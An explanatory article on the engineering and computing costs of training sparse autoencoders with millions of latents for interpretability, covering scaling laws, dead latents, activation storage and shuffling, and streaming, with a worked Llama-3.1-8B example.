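# The engineering and computing cost of training sparse dictionaries with millions of latents

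## What is being trained, and which resources does it use?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or sparse dictionary, is a neural network with one hidden layer that represents a language model's internal state using a few active units out of a very large number. Researchers train dictionaries for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute and how. With a good dictionary, they can identify which concepts a model is using at some point in a text, follow a chain of inference through the model, or change the model's behaviour by turning a unit up or down. In 2023, a dictionary with a hundred thousand units was large. By the middle of 2024, the largest had more than thirty million, and training at that size poses serious computation, memory and storage problems.

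### Activations, latents and sparsity

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a result from it and adds that result to it. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector for one token at one place in the network, and d is the number of entries in that vector.

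The entries mean little individually. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One likely explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a weighted combination of neurons. With more concepts than neurons, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so they interfere slightly with one another. The network can tolerate this interference because few concepts occur together. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) notes that only a small fraction of all concepts is relevant in any given context, although the activations themselves are dense.

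A dictionary is meant to undo the mixing. Its units are called latents (many papers say "features"), and the number of latents, n, is its width. Each latent has an encoder direction, which detects a pattern in the activation, and a decoder direction, which helps reconstruct the activation. The encoder scores every latent, an activation rule selects the few that are active, and the decoder adds up their decoder directions. If the sum is close to the original activation, the active latents describe that activation fairly well, and a person can study each latent by reading the texts on which it is active.

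Sparsity keeps that list short enough to read, and it also makes the problem solvable. When n is larger than d, infinitely many combinations of latents rebuild the same activation, so choosing one requires a further condition, which here is that nearly all latents are zero. Finding the sparsest exact answer is NP-hard, which means no known method does it quickly in general, and many of the classic approximations run a search for every data point. An SAE replaces the search with one matrix multiplication and a cut-off. Bricken and colleagues chose this weaker method partly because it can handle billions of data points and partly because they worried that a stronger one might recover features that the language model itself cannot access.

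### The equations

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, define their dictionaries with two equations:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is an activation and b is a vector of d learned numbers, which the dictionary subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. The encoder matrix W_enc has n rows and d columns, and each row is the encoder direction of one latent. Multiplying W_enc by x − b gives n pre-activations, one per latent. TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, so k of the n entries of z are active. The decoder matrix W_dec has d rows and n columns, and each column is the decoder direction of one latent. The reconstruction x̂ is b plus a weighted sum of k of these columns. Training uses activations without labels and adjusts the weights to reduce ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the activation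 and its reconstruction.

Other activation rules can be used in place of TopK. ReLU, the rule in earlier dictionaries, keeps every positive pre-activation and sets the negative ones to zero. This would leave many latents active, so the training loss includes an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the latents' values, that pushes them towards zero. The penalty also shrinks the values of latents that should be active, and it controls the number of active latents only indirectly. TopK sets this number directly and needs no penalty. In tests by Gao and colleagues, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU at equal sparsity, and the difference grew with dictionary width. They acknowledge that forcing exactly k latents on every token is probably not ideal, since some tokens carry more content than others. A variant called BatchTopK therefore fixes only the average number of active latents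 per token across a batch.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold θ. Pre-activations above θ pass through unchanged and those below become zero, so the number of active latents varies from token to token. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) compared the rules on Google's Gemma 2 9B with 131,072 latents. JumpReLU reconstructed at least as faithfully as TopK at any given sparsity. It also checks each latent separately, whereas TopK has to compare the scores of all latents to find the largest. Under every rule, a dictionary of fixed width generally reconstructs less accurately when fewer latents are active.

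W_enc has n × d entries and W_dec has d × n, so together they have 2 × n × d weights. The vector b adds d more and JumpReLU's thresholds add n, both negligible by comparison. The sparsity k does not affect the count, because a dictionary has to store all its latents even though it uses only a few on any one token.

### From thousands of latents to millions

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. By the formula above, the widest dictionary had about 134 million weights. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Its three dictionaries had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents, so the largest was 256 times as wide as Bricken and colleagues' widest. Two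 weeks later, OpenAI announced a dictionary of 16 million latents that Gao and colleagues had trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens.

Of the three dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the two wider ones represent some concepts in more detail and add others. A latent for San Francisco in the narrowest dictionary corresponds to two latents in the next and eleven more specific ones in the widest. The two wider dictionaries also have a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart nearby in the narrowest. The widest, with 34 million latents, still missed some concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them.

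Whether a concept gets its own latent depends largely on how often it appears. Templeton and colleagues looked for latents for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and compared the results with how common each name is in text. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of living latents, which excludes dead latents, which stay inactive over long stretches of data. To have that chance, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion living latents. OpenAI likewise expects that mapping all the concepts in a frontier model may take billions or trillions of latents.

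This is good evidence that rare, specific concepts need wide dictionaries, but weaker evidence that wider is better in general. A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction, because latents combine. For example, a latent for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York State together pick out New York City. Reconstruction error also overstates the benefit of width, as Gao and colleagues point out, because a choice from a longer list conveys more information. An infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent and explain nothing. Gao and colleagues' other measures, such as whether a dictionary contains latents for concepts chosen in advance, did generally improve with width. But *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception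 on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. When the outputs of its attention layers were replaced with reconstructions, dictionaries of 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less reliably than dictionaries of 16,000.

### A dictionary larger than its model

To make the costs easier to follow, all later calculations use the same model and dictionary settings. The model is Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta with about 8 billion weights. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 32 layers and d = 4,096. The dictionary reads the residual stream midway through the model. It has n = 1,048,576 latents, with k = 64 active on each token, and trains on 8 billion tokens.

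Each of these choices has a precedent. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) mainly uses layer 15 of the same model. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) uses k = 64 on Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. The width matches the narrowest dictionary trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, and the 8 billion activations match the number in the 2023 study. But the combination is more ambitious than most current work on models of this size. The widest dictionaries in both 2026 papers have about 131,000 latents, an eighth as many as here.

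The dictionary has 2 × 1,048,576 × 4,096 weights, or about 8.6 billion. This makes it larger than the whole language model, although it describes the model's state at only one of 32 layers. Only 64 of the 1,048,576 latents are active on any single token. Most of the engineering that makes such dictionaries practical to train relies on the fact that only a few of the stored weights matter for a given token.

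### The path of one token

Training draws on four resources:

- **Computation:** Engineers count it in FLOPs, floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.
- **Accelerator memory:** This is the fast memory attached to a GPU or similar chip, and it has to hold whatever the chip is working on; the H100 GPUs that Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model have 80 GB each.
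- **Disk:** Disks are slower and far larger, and they keep data until a program needs it.
- **Bandwidth:** This is the rate at which data can move between any two of these places, or from one accelerator to another, where Meta's clusters had links of 400 gigabits per second.

Memory is often the first limit. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire, reports that GPU memory limits dictionary size, and fits 1,048,576 latents on a single GPU by storing some of the numbers used in training at lower precision. These dictionaries are for Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-3B, which are smaller than Llama-3.1-8B.

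Suppose the word "bridge" appears in a web page in the training text. Llama-3.1-8B first processes the page up to that word in an ordinary forward pass, which uses FLOPs and requires memory for the language model's weights. The pass can stop at the middle layer because the dictionary doesn't use the layers above it. The resources needed for this step depend on the language model and the amount of text, not on the width of the dictionary. They are manageable even for very large models. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, adapted software for serving models and collected 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters.

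The result for "bridge" is a vector of 4,096 numbers. The training program can use it immediately or write it to disk. Storing it takes disk space and uses bandwidth for both writing and reading, but lets the program train several dictionaries from one forward pass. Koriagin and colleagues describe this storage as a frequent bottleneck.

The vector next joins a batch, the group of tokens that the program processes before it updates any weights. Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens, where earlier work had typically used 2,048 or 4,096, because large batches keep many accelerators busy. The encoder multiplies the vector for "bridge" by all 1,048,576 encoder directions, which takes many FLOPs and leaves more than a million pre-activations in memory for this one token. TopK searches them for the 64 largest. The decoder then needs only 64 columns of its matrix, which reduces computation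 if the software has a sparse kernel, a GPU routine that computes only the entries belonging to active latents.

The error is the original vector minus the reconstruction. The program works backwards from the error to compute the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would change the error. For "bridge", the reconstruction error gives a gradient only for the weights of the 64 active latents and for b. Other tokens in the batch activate other latents, and the program averages the gradients over all the tokens.

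An optimiser, usually Adam, then updates the weights. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. Memory must therefore hold several numbers for each of the 8.6 billion weights, including those of latents that no token in the batch activated. When these numbers do not fit in one accelerator's memory, engineers split the dictionary across several accelerators (sharding), which must then exchange data at every step.

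This process repeats with each new batch until the dictionary has trained on 8 billion tokens. Templeton and colleagues note that, with d and the other settings fixed, the computation needed to train the dictionary grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps.

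## How many latents and training tokens are needed?

Training computation depends on width multiplied by the number of training tokens, so an engineer can use the same amount of computation to train a wide dictionary briefly or a narrow one for longer. To choose between them, researchers fit scaling laws, formulas that predict the error of a large run from the errors of many smaller ones. These laws give fairly similar estimates of how much computation extra width requires. The benefit is harder to predict, because some of the added latents may never become active and others may represent concepts that the dictionary already covers.

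### Dividing a fixed amount of computation

Gao and colleagues compared two rules, using dictionaries for GPT-4 and for GPT-2 small, a much smaller OpenAI model from 2019. Under the first, they fixed the amount of computation and chose the width and number of tokens that gave the lowest reconstruction error, even if more training would have lowered it further. Under the second, they fixed the width and trained until the error had almost stopped falling, however much computation that took.

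Under the first rule, the error on GPT-4 followed

L = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

where C is the computation as a fraction of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. L is the normalised error, which is the reconstruction error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation. The 0.09 is a floor that more computation does not remove. The exponent is so small that halving the rest of the error takes about 3,800 times as much computation.

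Developers of language models plan their training runs by the first rule, but Gao and colleagues call it "arguably unprincipled" for dictionaries. It makes sense to minimise a language model's prediction error because the model's purpose is to predict text, whereas people train a dictionary to obtain its latents, and reconstruction error overstates the benefit of making it wider. In practice, Gao and colleagues would stop training somewhere between the points given by the two rules. They did not have enough compute to train their own dictionary of 16 million latents to convergence.

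Templeton and colleagues used the first rule for Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries with many combinations of width and number of steps, and judged each by its training loss, which combines reconstruction error with the L1 penalty. As computation increased, the best width grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. On this trend, an engineer with 100 times the computation would train slightly more than 10 times the latents on slightly less than 10 times the tokens. They note that the trend may change at larger budgets.

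Newer results on Llama-3.1-8B support the same conclusion. Koriagin and colleagues trained dictionaries of four widths with three token budgets, all with an average of 32 active latents per token. The table gives the best explained variance (the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures) for each combination of width and token budget.

| Latents | 128 million tokens | 640 million tokens | 1.28 billion tokens |
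|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 63.9% | 65.2% | 65.3% |
| 32,000 | 66.1% | 68.0% | 68.1% |
| 64,000 | 66.5% | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| 128,000 | 67.3% | 71.1% | 72.0% |

Doubling the width and halving the tokens leaves the dictionary's computation unchanged, so the last two columns contain three comparisons at equal computation. The wider dictionary explains more variance in all three. With 32,000 latents and 640 million tokens, explained variance is 2.7 percentage points higher than with 16,000 latents and 1.28 billion tokens. The advantage shrinks to 1.9 points at the next pair of widths and 0.8 points at the widest. However, extra width can add little when there are too few tokens. On 128 million tokens, going from 32,000 to 128,000 latents quadruples the computation and adds only 1.2 points.

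### What doubling the width costs

When Gao and colleagues trained to convergence, the number of tokens needed grew with the number of latents, n, as about n^0.6 on GPT-2 small and n^0.65 on GPT-4. Larger dictionaries also needed a lower learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. The largest rate at which training still converged was proportional to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of latents halved it.

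The cost of doubling the width follows from these exponents. In dense training, where the program computes a score for every latent on every token, the cost per token is proportional to n. Multiplying by the number of tokens gives

cost ∝ n × n^0.65 = n^1.65

and 2^1.65 is about 3.1. Doubling the width therefore costs about 3.1 times as much, and making a dictionary 16 times as wide costs about 97 times as much. With the GPT-2 exponent, doubling costs about 3.0 times as much.

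By this measure, the 8 billion tokens planned for the Llama dictionary are probably too few for convergence. In one sweep by Gao and colleagues, dictionaries with 65,536 latents needed between 2.0 and 7.9 billion tokens, depending on the learning rate. The Llama dictionary is 16 times as wide, so multiplying by 16^0.6, or about 5, suggests it needs 10 to 40 billion tokens. This is only a rough guide, because the sweep used a different language model.

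The trend can't continue indefinitely, and at some width the number of training tokens must start to grow nearly in proportion to the number of latents, n. If each token activates k latents, the average latent is active on k × T / n tokens over a run of T tokens. For the Llama dictionary, that is 64 × 8 billion / 1,048,576, or about 488,000 tokens. When T grows as n^0.65, this average falls by about a fifth each time n doubles. Gao and colleagues point out that the average would eventually approach zero, leaving latents with almost no data to learn from.

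Templeton and colleagues also conclude that training data should grow in proportion to the number of latents, but by a different argument. If a dictionary needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn a latent for it, the data needed for n latents is proportional to n. Training compute then grows as n², so doubling the number of latents quadruples the compute.

### How much the error falls

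For dictionaries trained to convergence on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted a joint law for width and sparsity. With k = 64, their formula simplifies to

L ≈ 1.79 × n^(−0.19) + 0.19

This scaling law gives a normalised error of about 0.313 at 1,048,576 latents and 0.297 at twice that width. Explained variance is one minus the normalised error, so doubling the width raises it from about 69% to 70% and takes 3.1 times as much compute. The exponent depends on k, the number of latents active on each token, and extra width helps more when k is larger.

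The fit by Koriagin and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B also leaves little room for improvement. It has separate terms for limited width and limited data, and a ceiling of 76% at an average of 32 active latents, whatever the width or amount of data. Their best dictionary already explains 72%, so at most 4 points remain. However, their widest dictionary has only an eighth as many latents as the example here, and the fit is less accurate for wide dictionaries that have had too little training.

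Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries with k = 32 on a series of models with GPT-4's architecture. Dictionaries for larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as width increased. A width that works well on a small model is therefore likely to be too small for a large one.

The right width may vary between layers of the same model. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to 844 public dictionaries covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The benefit of width differed between layers, and the curvature and intrinsic dimension of a layer's activations predicted the difference better than the layer's depth did. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which activations vary locally. In a separate test on synthetic data, intrinsic dimension controlled how quickly the error fell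 with width, while curvature controlled how much error remained at the largest width. Most of the Gemma layers had comparable dictionaries of only two widths, so their fits can't show whether the error stops falling or keeps falling slowly.

### Error settles before the latents do

The latents can still be changing when reconstruction error makes training look finished. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with dictionaries trained on 500 million. At 25 million tokens, reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as at 500 million.

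They then paired each latent with its closest counterpart in the 500-million-token dictionary. A latent counted as recovered if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means identical directions. For one type of dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, the recovered share was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. The share was still rising steeply after the error had levelled off.

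Even dictionaries trained on the same data learn substantially different latents if they start from different random weights, so a perfect match between dictionaries is not a realistic target. The token budget should still depend on the dictionary's purpose, because a dictionary that only has to reconstruct activations needs far fewer tokens than one whose individual latents researchers want to study.

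### Dead latents

Only active latents receive a gradient, so a latent that stops activating also stops learning and may stay dead for the rest of training. Dense training still computes a dead latent's score on every token, so the latent takes as much compute as a live one.

Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. By this test, 2% of latents were dead in their dictionary with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. The largest dictionary had eight times as many latents as the middle one but only about four times as many living ones, or 12 million. Gao and colleagues found only 7% dead in their 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4, which left about 15 million living latents, more than in Templeton's largest dictionary. The language models and activation rules also differed,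 so the training method may not explain the whole gap. But Gao and colleagues separately tested their methods for preventing dead latents on GPT-2 small, with 2 million latents, and up to 90% died when they used none of these methods.

Two methods accounted for most of the difference. The first is tied initialisation, which starts each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. Each latent therefore starts out adding the pattern it detects to the reconstruction. The two directions can diverge during training.

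The second is an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which gives dead latents something to learn from:

1. The program flags every latent that has been inactive for a set number of tokens, typically 10 million.
2. It computes the usual reconstruction x̂ and the remaining error, e = x − x̂.
3. Among the dead latents, it selects those with the highest pre-activations. The number is a power of two close to d/2, which would be 2,048 for Llama-3.1-8B.
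4. The decoder uses only these latents to produce ê, an estimate of the error.
5. The program adds ‖e − ê‖² to the training loss with a small weight, typically 1/32.

Dead latents therefore learn to represent what the active ones miss, and some become useful enough to activate again. AuxK adds only about 10% to the computation because the encoder has already scored every latent, including the dead ones, and that scoring takes most of the computation. AuxK mainly adds a second selection step and a decoder pass over a small number of latents.

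AuxK does not revive every kind of dead latent. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that many latents are dead before training begins. If the activations have a large average μ, the score of a latent with encoder direction w splits into two parts:

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The first part is the same on every token, so if it is strongly negative, no token can make the latent active. AuxK ignores latents with negative scores, so it cannot revive them. The remedy is to start the vector b, which the encoder subtracts from every activation, at the average activation. This takes almost no extra compute. On ESM3, a protein model, a dictionary of 2,048 latents with this correction captured 100 known biological concepts, while an uncorrected dictionary of 8,192 captured 73. Gao and colleagues already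 started b at a type of average, and Simon and colleagues could train dictionaries without dead latents on every language model they tried. A large average is therefore a greater risk for protein and vision models than for language models.

High sparsity is another cause. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) used an auxiliary loss like AuxK and found that dictionaries with a lower k took much longer to clear their dead latents, especially when they had many. Some still had dead latents when training ended.

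The number of living latents, meaning those active on at least one input, can guide the choice of width. *ELROND* (2026), a study of image-generating models, compared dictionaries of 2,048 to 65,536 latents trained on the same 50,000 inputs. Width increased 32-fold across these dictionaries, but the number of living latents increased only about 6-fold, from 1,497 to 9,228, and the researchers chose the narrowest dictionary. The widest had more latents than there were inputs, so a lack of data may partly explain why so many of its latents were never active.

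The count also becomes less reliable as dictionaries grow. A latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens has about a 1% chance of being active in a sample of 10 million, so the standard test would nearly always label it dead. AuxK could then train it on unrelated errors and pull it away from its concept. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses synthetic data, provides some evidence of this mislabelling at a smaller scale. Latents that appeared dead in very sparse dictionaries were still occasionally active, but too rarely for the test to detect.

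### Rare concepts and the manifold objection

The main argument for very wide dictionaries is the pattern from Claude 3 Sonnet, in which rarer concepts needed proportionally more latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show why this pattern would arise in a simple case. If each concept is either present or absent, and one latent is enough to represent it, a dictionary with n latents reaches its lowest training loss by giving one latent to each of the n most frequent concepts. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves a similar result under broader assumptions, showing that as a dictionary grows, it approximately recovers more of the basic concepts, starting with the most common.

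If this is right, learning a concept that is ten times as rare requires about ten times as many latents. It also requires about ten times as many tokens, if each concept must appear a fixed number of times in the training data. Together, these multiply the training compute by about 100.

Michaud and colleagues object that added latents may not represent new concepts. Some concepts vary continuously and may occupy a curved surface, or manifold, instead of a single direction. The days of the week, for example, could lie around a circle. A few latents can reconstruct every point on a circle, but in their experiments the training loss kept falling as they added dozens more, each active on a shorter arc. If the circle represents a common concept, dividing it more finely may reduce the loss more than learning a rare concept would.

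Their model describes this competition with two exponents. The frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a concept with m latents is proportional to m^−β. When β is large, a few latents capture nearly all of a concept. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the width n. If β is smaller, it grows only as n^((1+β)/(1+α)), and common manifolds take up a growing share of the latents. In one simulation, only the most frequent concept was a manifold, yet a dictionary with 100 million latents found just 3 million concepts.

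Whether real dictionaries behave like this depends on their α and β, which nobody has measured directly. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. Their most speculative estimates of α, taken from scaling laws for language models, are 0.07 and 0.34. Both exceed 0.05, which would put dictionaries in the wasteful regime.

Other evidence makes this less likely. A hollow sphere represents a concept that always appears with the same strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the strength vary, as it appears to in real models, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. Latents that divide up a manifold should also have nearly identical decoder directions, and the researchers found few such latents in public dictionaries for Gemma 2. They found more in an image-recognition model, but these may be duplicates, and they leave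 the question open.

Milder forms of the problem do occur. In the wider Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, for example, the San Francisco latent split into narrower ones, which added useful detail but few new subjects. He et al. suggest that similar splitting may explain why their wider dictionaries were less reliable on attention outputs. With the number of active latents held fixed, broad, stable latents may have split into narrower, less consistent ones.

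## Must the activations be stored, and how many different ones are needed?

Training a dictionary requires an activation for every token in the training budget, and an engineer can supply these in three ways. The first is to save every activation to disk before training starts. The second, called streaming, is to generate activations with the language model during training and discard each one after use. The third is to save a smaller set and replay it, so that the dictionary trains on each activation several times. Saving everything takes the most disk space, streaming requires running the language model again for each new dictionary, and replay gives the dictionary fewer different examples to learn from.

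### How much space the activations take

In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, each of the 4,096 entries in a Llama-3.1-8B activation takes 2 bytes, so the whole vector takes 8,192 bytes. For the 8 billion tokens of the running example, one layer's activations take

8,192 bytes × 8 billion ≈ 66 TB

The text takes up far less space than the activations. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), who trained 256 dictionaries on the same model in *Llama Scope*, count 2 bytes per token of text, or 16 GB for the same 8 billion tokens.

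The width of the dictionary does not affect this total, but the number format does. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) stored activations from the Gemma 2 models as 32-bit numbers, which take twice the space of 16-bit ones. For Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion activations from one place in the network took about 110 TB. The extra precision seems to bring little benefit, as He and colleagues used bfloat16 throughout and cite evidence from the Gemma dictionaries that the two formats perform similarly.

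### Why tokens from different documents must be mixed

A language model processes text in order, so its activations come out one document after another, and those from the same document are highly correlated. Without mixing, a batch of 4,096 tokens would contain only four documents if each were 1,024 tokens long, the limit that He and colleagues set. If one of them were about bridges, a quarter of the batch would push the weights towards representing bridges better, and latents for most other subjects would receive no gradient. The next batch would push the weights towards four other subjects.

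Training programs therefore shuffle the activations, but they may not have to shuffle the whole dataset at once. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled in buckets of about a million activations. In the running example, a bucket that size would take 8.2 GB, which fits in an ordinary server's memory. It would hold nearly 1,000 documents of 1,024 tokens, so a batch of 4,096 would contain about four tokens from each. Lieberum and colleagues suspect a perfect shuffle would not improve the results much, but they did not test this systematically.

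Anthropic shuffled far more data at once for Claude 3 Sonnet. OwnYourAI.com's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of an Anthropic engineering post, gives the size of the dataset as 100 TB. Anthropic's first program produced the shuffled data in chunks and reread the entire dataset for each chunk. With chunks of 100 GB, for example, such a program would read 100 TB a thousand times. The job came to take several days, and Anthropic replaced it with a distributed shuffle that works in several passes. The standard two-pass version of this method works as follows:

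1. Each machine reads its own part of the dataset once and sends every activation to an intermediate file chosen at random.
2. Each machine loads one intermediate file at a time, shuffles it in memory and writes the result to disk.

The machines read and write each activation only twice, however many chunks there are. If the intermediate files are too large for memory, another pass can divide them further. *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability*, Strad's summary of a discussion among Anthropic's researchers, gives a similar history, in which shuffling delayed experiments more and more until a redesign was worth the time. It describes petabytes of data, more than the 100 TB in the consultancy's summary. Both accounts are second-hand, so the details of Anthropic's method remain uncertain.

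### Writing and reading a stored dataset

Lieberum and colleagues trained on saved activations. They ran the Gemma models on text, dropped the activations for start-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens, shuffled the rest in buckets, and wrote them to hard drives as raw bytes in files of 10 to 20 GB. During training, they multiplied the activations from each place in the model by a fixed number to standardize their average size. Raw activations can differ in size by several orders of magnitude between layers, and this scaling let the researchers use the same training settings everywhere.

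By their calculations, storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again, so storage would save money even if the activations were reused only once. They expected many reuses, because they trained several dictionaries with different sparsity at each place in the model and wanted to be able to retrain any of them. Over the whole project they stored more than 20 petabytes of activations.

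The comparison depends on the language model and on the prices of disks and accelerators, as Lieberum and colleagues point out, and it may not hold for the running example. Generating an activation halfway through Llama-3.1-8B uses about 4 billion weights at roughly two FLOPs each, or 8 billion FLOPs per token. For 8 billion tokens, this is 6.4 × 10^19 FLOPs. One GPU running at 400 trillion FLOPs per second, roughly the rate of Meta's H100 GPUs when they trained Llama 3, would need about 44 hours. Renting cloud storage for 66 TB for several months could easily cost more than repeating those 44 hours of computation.

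Reading the data back is harder than writing it. A dictionary has only one hidden layer, so its training steps are short, and every step uses thousands of long vectors. A Gemma dictionary with 131,000 latents could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At about 14 KB per activation, the disks have to supply roughly 1.3 GB per second to keep up. A wider dictionary on the same chips would need a lower read speed, because each activation takes more computation.

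Much smaller projects have the same problem. *Training a sparse autoencoder in less than 30 minutes* describes storing activations from GPT-2 small in Amazon's cloud. Uploading the activations took less time than generating them. But the training program could use up to 800 MB per second, the activations for about 280,000 tokens, and reading at that speed took much more work.

When several dictionaries train at once, each needs its own supply of data. Lieberum and colleagues placed servers between the disks and the training programs so that the dictionaries could share each read. Each server handled one slice of the data for one place in the network. It kept several batches in memory, replacing the oldest with new ones, and sent batches to training programs on request. A program that crashed or ran slowly could miss some batches, so each program recorded which ones it had processed and picked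 up the rest when the server went through the data again. The dictionaries therefore did not all train on the same data in the same order. Lieberum and colleagues considered this a small drawback compared with the gain in efficiency, although it makes comparisons between dictionaries slightly less exact.

### Collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model

Generating the activations even once is a substantial job when the language model is very large. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* gives 100 tokens per second as an example of a simple program's speed. At that rate, collecting 3 billion activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking would take 347 days.

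Goodfire instead modified SGLang, an open-source inference server, which is a program that runs a language model for many users at once. Inference servers are fast because they merge requests from different users, cut long prompts into chunks and divide the model across several GPUs. All of this makes activations harder to collect, because they come out in fragments and mixed with those from other texts. Goodfire's system handles the problem in five steps:

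1. It uses only prefill, the phase in which a model reads a prompt and processes many tokens in parallel. The other phase, decode, generates one token at a time and is much slower per token. Goodfire prepared all the text in advance, including text generated by models, so the server only had to read it. This also meant that Goodfire did not need to support CUDA graphs, prerecorded sequences of GPU operations that mainly speed up decode.
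2. It copies the activations after the GPUs have merged their results. Kimi K2 Thinking runs on eight GPUs, and during parts of each layer's computation every GPU holds only a partial result. At the end of the layer, the GPUs combine these results and add them to the residual stream. By copying the residual stream at this point, Goodfire gets complete vectors and does not have to assemble them.
3. It puts each copy in a staging buffer, a reserved area of the GPU's own memory. A copy within GPU memory is fast, whereas the language model would have to wait for a direct transfer to the CPU.
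4. It moves the data to the CPU asynchronously, while the language model continues with the next tokens. The server adds a short record to a queue, with the location of the copy, the tokens it belongs to and a signal that shows when the copy is complete. A separate CPU thread waits for the signal and then transfers the data into pinned memory, a part of the CPU's memory that allows fast direct transfers from the GPU.
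5. It rebuilds each sequence. Another CPU thread separates the merged batches into individual texts, works out the original position of every token, including those from prompts that the server cut into chunks, and labels each activation with its source. It then compresses the data and writes it to disk.

A node with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten nodes finished the 3 billion tokens in about six hours, or roughly 480 GPU-hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler method would have taken close to a week on the same hardware. The compressed activations took up about 33 TB, or 11 KB per token, so the ten nodes together had to write about 1.5 GB per second.

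### Generating activations during training

Streaming activations from the language model during training avoids the need for large disks and fast reads. Llama Scope used this method for Llama-3.1-8B. Its program fills a buffer in memory with activations, shuffles them and trains the dictionary on random batches. When half the buffer has been used, training pauses while the language model refills that half, and the program then reshuffles the whole buffer. Each batch can therefore include activations from both old and new documents, although the program never shuffles the whole dataset.

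With this method, He and colleagues can train a dictionary for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single A100, an older Nvidia GPU. They estimate that saving the activations first would have required about 2 TB of storage and disks that read at least 500 MB per second. They recommend streaming for academic groups, which rarely have the storage systems of a large company.

The disadvantage of streaming appears when separate runs train dictionaries on the same layer, because each run has to generate the same activations again. He and colleagues trained dictionaries of two widths at each place, so training each width in its own run would mean generating the activations twice. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, also chose streaming for its training library. According to *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, the library can handle very large models and datasets without storing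 any activations, but trying different settings takes longer than it would with saved ones. If an engineer knows all the settings in advance, one stream can supply every dictionary at once. Lieberum and colleagues say that streaming would have been the better choice for them too in that case.

### Training repeatedly on a smaller set

Koriagin and colleagues found that reusing activations does little harm to reconstruction if the stored set is large enough, although early guidance on training dictionaries advised against any reuse. They tested every combination of four dictionary widths, three token budgets and eight stored-set sizes in 96 runs. The largest set contained a different activation for every token in the budget. The smallest contained 1/128 as many, so they repeated it 128 times to keep the total number of training tokens the same.

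Training on very small sets of activations gave poor results and removed most of the benefit of wider dictionaries. When trained for 128 million tokens with only 1 million different activations, dictionaries with 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 latents explained 58.0%, 58.7% and 58.6% of the variance, about 6 to 8 percentage points less than when every activation was different.

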